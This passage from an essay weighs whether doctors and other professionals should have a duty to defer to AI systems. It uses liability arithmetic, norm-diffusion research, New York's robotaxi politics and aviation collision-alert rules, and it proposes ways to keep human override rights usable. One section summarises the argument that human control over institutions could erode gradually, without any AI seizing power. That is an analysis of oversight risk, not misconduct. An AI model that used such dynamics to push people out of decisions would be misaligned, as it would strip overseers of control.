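Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is right. If she overrules it when it is right, she has a 70% chance of being held liable. If she follows it when it is wrong, she has a 30% chance. Overruling it therefore carries a 28% risk of liability (0.4 × 0.7), and following it carries an 18% risk (0.6 × 0.3). If she wants to protect herself, she will follow the AI, although she thinks it is probably wrong.

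| How sure she is that the AI is wrong | Risk if she overrules | Risk if she follows | Safer for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 15% | Follow |
| 60% | 28% | 18% | Follow |
| 70% | 21% | 21% | Equal |
| 80% | 14% | 24% | Overrule |

If *a* is the chance of liability for a mistaken override and *b* is the chance of liability for mistakenly following the AI, overruling the AI is legally safer for the clinician only when her confidence that it is wrong exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is 70% in this example. If both kinds of mistake harm patients equally, overruling is better for patients whenever her confidence exceeds 50%. In 100 cases like this one, where her confidence is 60%, she would make 60 mistakes by following the AI and 40 by overruling it, so following it to avoid liability would harm 20 more patients.

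The percentages are far higher than any doctor's real risk of losing a lawsuit, but only their ratio affects the threshold, which would still be 70% if the chances of liability were 0.7% and 0.3%. The true ratio is unknown. In the brain bleed experiment described earlier, 73% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI, and 50% did when both had missed the bleed. That ratio would put the threshold at about 59%, and the doctor in the example would then have almost no legal reason to prefer one choice over the other.

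Other deterrents could raise the threshold again. If writing the note and arguing with a manager bother the doctor as much as an extra 5% risk of liability, she will need to be more than 75% sure before she overrules the AI. A malpractice insurer could add to the pressure to defer by charging less to hospitals whose doctors seldom overrule the AI, although there is little public evidence that any insurer does. Even without the threat of lawsuits, hospitals that want to save money on doctors have a reason to encourage deference.

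A duty to defer could also displace human authority more slowly, through loss of skill. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the AI in 1,000 cases. In 200 of them she is 80% sure she is right, and she is right in 160. Overruling the AI in all 200 corrects 160 errors and adds 40, a net gain of 120. If years of easy agreement leave her able to reach that confidence in only 50 cases, the net gain falls to 30. Her manager may then reasonably question whether the hospital should pay for so much of her time.

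At that point, deferring may be the right policy for the hospital's current patients, even if the hospital was wrong to start encouraging it. Advocates of deference could cite the doctors' poor record as proof that deference had been right all along, even though it had helped to produce that record.

### Advocates and tipping points

A habit of following the AI becomes a norm when people start to disapprove of those who don't. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink studied how norms such as votes for women spread between countries. First, advocates whom they call norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass of countries. Once that tipping point is reached, many others follow quickly, partly because they want to be respectable. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

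Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of countries have adopted it, and that some countries matter more than others. By May 1997, about 60 governments, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines. More than 120 signed a treaty that December.

Robotaxis have advocates of this kind, some with commercial backing. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes a group launched in September 2026 to bring the cars to New York. The group presents its case as one about traffic safety, and its supporters include Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the city council, and Mark Schroeder, a former head of the state's motor vehicle department. Commercial backing does not make the safety argument false, but it explains how the group can pay for an office and staff to promote it.

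The sums involved are easy to exaggerate. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports the two companies' combined spending on lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026, but $12.7 million of that total came from an Uber-backed group campaigning about insurance.

In medicine, the most effective advocates of a duty to defer to AI may be the committees that write guidelines. New norms spread more easily when they seem to follow from ones people already accept, and doctors already believe that they should base treatment on evidence. Advocates can therefore argue, without attacking doctors' final authority, that good doctors use the best evidence, that the AI is the best evidence, and that a doctor who keeps overruling it should explain why.

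The one-third figure comes from countries and may not apply to hospitals or state courts. One large buyer, such as Medicare or a national screening programme, could matter more than hundreds of small clinics. Adoption of a norm of deference would also be harder to count than adoption of a landmine treaty, because doctors don't announce when they stop overruling an AI system, even if their hospital announced buying it. The use of AI could publicly pass a tipping point without any record of the change in who really decides, unless hospitals publish how often their doctors disagree with the system and what happens when they do.

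### Why the change could be hard to reverse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. If AI replaces that work, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

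Much of the argument concerns whole economies and states, but parts of it apply to hospitals. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to competitors that don't. A clinic that pays two radiologists to check its AI has higher costs than one that pays a half-time radiologist to sign its reports. If patients and insurers can't see the difference in quality, the first clinic has to copy the second or lose money.

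Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop building skills that they expect machines to replace. In an early example, fear of AI discouraged some medical students from entering radiology. If enough students choose other fields for this reason, hospitals will be short of radiologists and will need the AI whether or not it has become good enough.

Institutions can't easily rescue one another, because the same pressures affect them all. Voters might ask the government to protect human decisions, but companies that profit from AI can use some of the profit to influence the government. Officials might promise to review the machines' decisions, but if those decisions are too complex for people to follow, the reviewers will need AI of their own. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could go on voting and holding office while having little effect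 on what governments do. Similarly, a radiologist who signs every report and changes none would still hold the job but have little effect on what the reports say.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Progress could stall, or a bad enough failure could lead hospitals to rebuild what they had given up, though how easily they could do so would depend on what was left.

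Experience with the older devices suggests that recovery depends on having a comparison group and enough trained staff. Some radiologists still read mammograms without the software, so researchers could show that unaided reading was at least as good. Medicare later stopped paying separately for the software. Trials of fetal monitors gave a fairly clear answer decades ago, but hospitals would have to hire and train staff to act on it. Recovery would be hardest from a diagnostic monoculture, which would leave no comparison group and too few doctors.

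Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to many duties to defer at once, each reasonable for its own task, that together leave few people able to judge whether the machines are still performing well. It doesn't show that one hospital's duty to defer would lead to the loss of human control over society. Countries have required pilots to obey collision alerts for more than 20 years without handing air travel over to machines.

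### New York's resistance to robotaxis

A state can also prevent the process by not allowing the machine to be used. New York law requires a licensed driver to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel. In early 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February. Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) quotes her spokesman saying "the support was not there", including in the legislature.

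In New York City, Waymo had a permit to test up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, with a human at the wheel and no paying passengers. Mayor Zohran Mamdani let the permit expire in March. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions, and notes that the company was operating in 10 other American cities.

New York's opponents of robotaxis raised safety concerns, but jobs were central to their case. Bhairavi Desai leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers. She argued that job losses elsewhere in the state would spread to the city because the industry has no practical boundary between the two. Her argument supports protecting drivers' incomes rather than giving people the final say over machines, and the opposition could weaken if Waymo or the state offered drivers enough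 compensation.

Senator Luis Sepulveda's bill would require vehicles for hire to have a human driver behind the wheel who is, in the text Reason quotes, "engaged in the task of driving". On a plain reading, someone who only watched the machine would not meet this requirement. The bill would therefore avoid creating a human supervisor with nothing to do, but it would also give up most of the safety that a driverless car might offer.

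City Journal complains that the state demands safety evidence that would take billions of miles to collect, while preventing Waymo from collecting it. This is only partly fair, since Waymo can collect most of that evidence in other cities. But New York's traffic is unusual, and nobody will know how the cars perform in it without a local trial.

When some places refuse a technology, people elsewhere can compare outcomes with and without it. The refusal also preserves the skills and businesses that would be needed if the technology disappointed. But if the technology is safer, people in the places that refuse it suffer harm it could have prevented. New Yorkers hit by human drivers, for example, benefit little from providing a comparison for researchers in Phoenix.

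### Failures that people can see

Accidents can slow or speed up the spread of a norm of deference. The New Republic reports that Waymo suspended service in San Antonio after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road. California's freeway order, described earlier, was another response to visible mistakes. People can easily film such incidents, which are hard to excuse, so regulators have a reason to keep human controls even when the overall record is good.

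The Überlingen collision had the opposite effect. A crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the collision-avoidance system's, and 71 people died. Within two months, ICAO was urging governments to have pilots follow the system when the two conflict. A single accident is weak evidence about whether the controller or the system is usually right, but this one had so much influence because investigators could reconstruct both instructions to the second and say what would have happened if the crew had followed the system.

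Medical AI will seldom fail so visibly, because the patients whose tumours it misses will be scattered among many hospitals. But a doctor who overrules a correct warning leaves a clear record of her mistake. If doctors' mistakes are easier to see than the AI's, public opinion may shift towards deferring to AI even when both make the same number of mistakes.

### Making an override right usable

The doctor in the liability example needs a rule that treats wrongly overruling the AI and wrongly deferring to it alike. If her chance of liability for wrongly overruling it fell from 70% to 30%, she would overrule it whenever she was more than 50% sure that it was wrong. The standard of care proposed by Froomkin and colleagues could have roughly this effect, because overruling the AI would not be enough to prove negligence.

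Full immunity would go too far. If the chance of liability for a mistaken override fell to 10% while the chance for mistakenly following the AI stayed at 30%, the threshold for overriding would drop to a 25% chance that the AI was wrong. She would have a legal reason to overrule the AI even when she thought it was probably right. Raising the chance of liability for mistakenly following the AI to 70% would also restore the balance, but she would face a high risk whatever she did and might refuse to work with the system.

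Hospitals control some of the other pressures on doctors to defer. In difficult cases, they could ask doctors for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, so that agreeing is no longer quicker. They could also forbid managers to judge doctors by how often they agree with the system. Managers who want to find careless overrides should check how many overrides were right.

The right to overrule an AI is also useful only if the person who holds it is paying attention. Some airport scanners insert fake images of weapons into pictures of luggage to check whether staff notice them. A hospital could plant a few false AI reports among the real ones and reveal each one before anyone acted on it. This would test whether radiologists still catch the AI's mistakes, but the tests would have to be rare enough not to delay real patients.

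Froomkin and colleagues suggest that countries with centralised health systems might solve the problem administratively. A national health service could fund independent readings and set workloads for every hospital at once, so no hospital would lose money by acting alone. American hospitals depend more on private insurers and the courts, which makes common rules harder to arrange.

### Where the two norms can coexist

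A doctor can have a duty to use AI and still hold final authority, as long as she is free to reject its answer. A hospital could even require her to act on an alert without requiring her to believe it. For example, it might require a radiologist to read a scan within ten minutes if the AI flags it for bleeding, but leave the diagnosis to her.

A true duty to defer is harder to combine with human authority, but aviation does so within narrow limits. According to *ACAS Bulletin 22*, pilots must obey the controller until the aircraft's collision avoidance system issues an alert to climb or descend, which they must follow at once. IATA, the airlines' trade association, includes an exception when following the alert would endanger the aircraft. Once the danger has passed, the pilots return to the controller's instructions.

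The duty suits collision alerts for reasons that seldom apply to diagnosis. The crew has seconds to act, the system coordinates its advice with the other aircraft's system, and a crew that ignores the advice can make a maneuver that depends on both aircraft fail. A radiologist usually has minutes or hours, may know things about the patient that aren't available to the AI, and doesn't make another hospital's diagnosis more dangerous by disagreeing. An automated defibrillator is more like a collision alert. It detects whether a heart rhythm calls for a shock, and an untrained bystander with a dying patient has good reason to follow its instructions.

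Under ICAO's rules, the pilot in command remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision. That is fair when a pilot ignores an alert without good reason, but it would be unfair to blame a pilot for following an alert that turned out to be wrong. By the same reasoning, a hospital that orders its doctors to follow an AI in certain emergencies should answer for the AI's mistakes.

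People keep final authority over aircraft collision alerts by setting the rules in advance. Governments agreed when pilots must obey the alerts, what the exceptions are and how to train for them, and they can change those rules. For such authority to be effective in medicine, hospitals would need doctors who can still judge cases without the AI, and records that compare their judgments with the AI's. A hospital could make the duty to defer expire unless a new comparison showed that patients still did better when doctors followed the AI.
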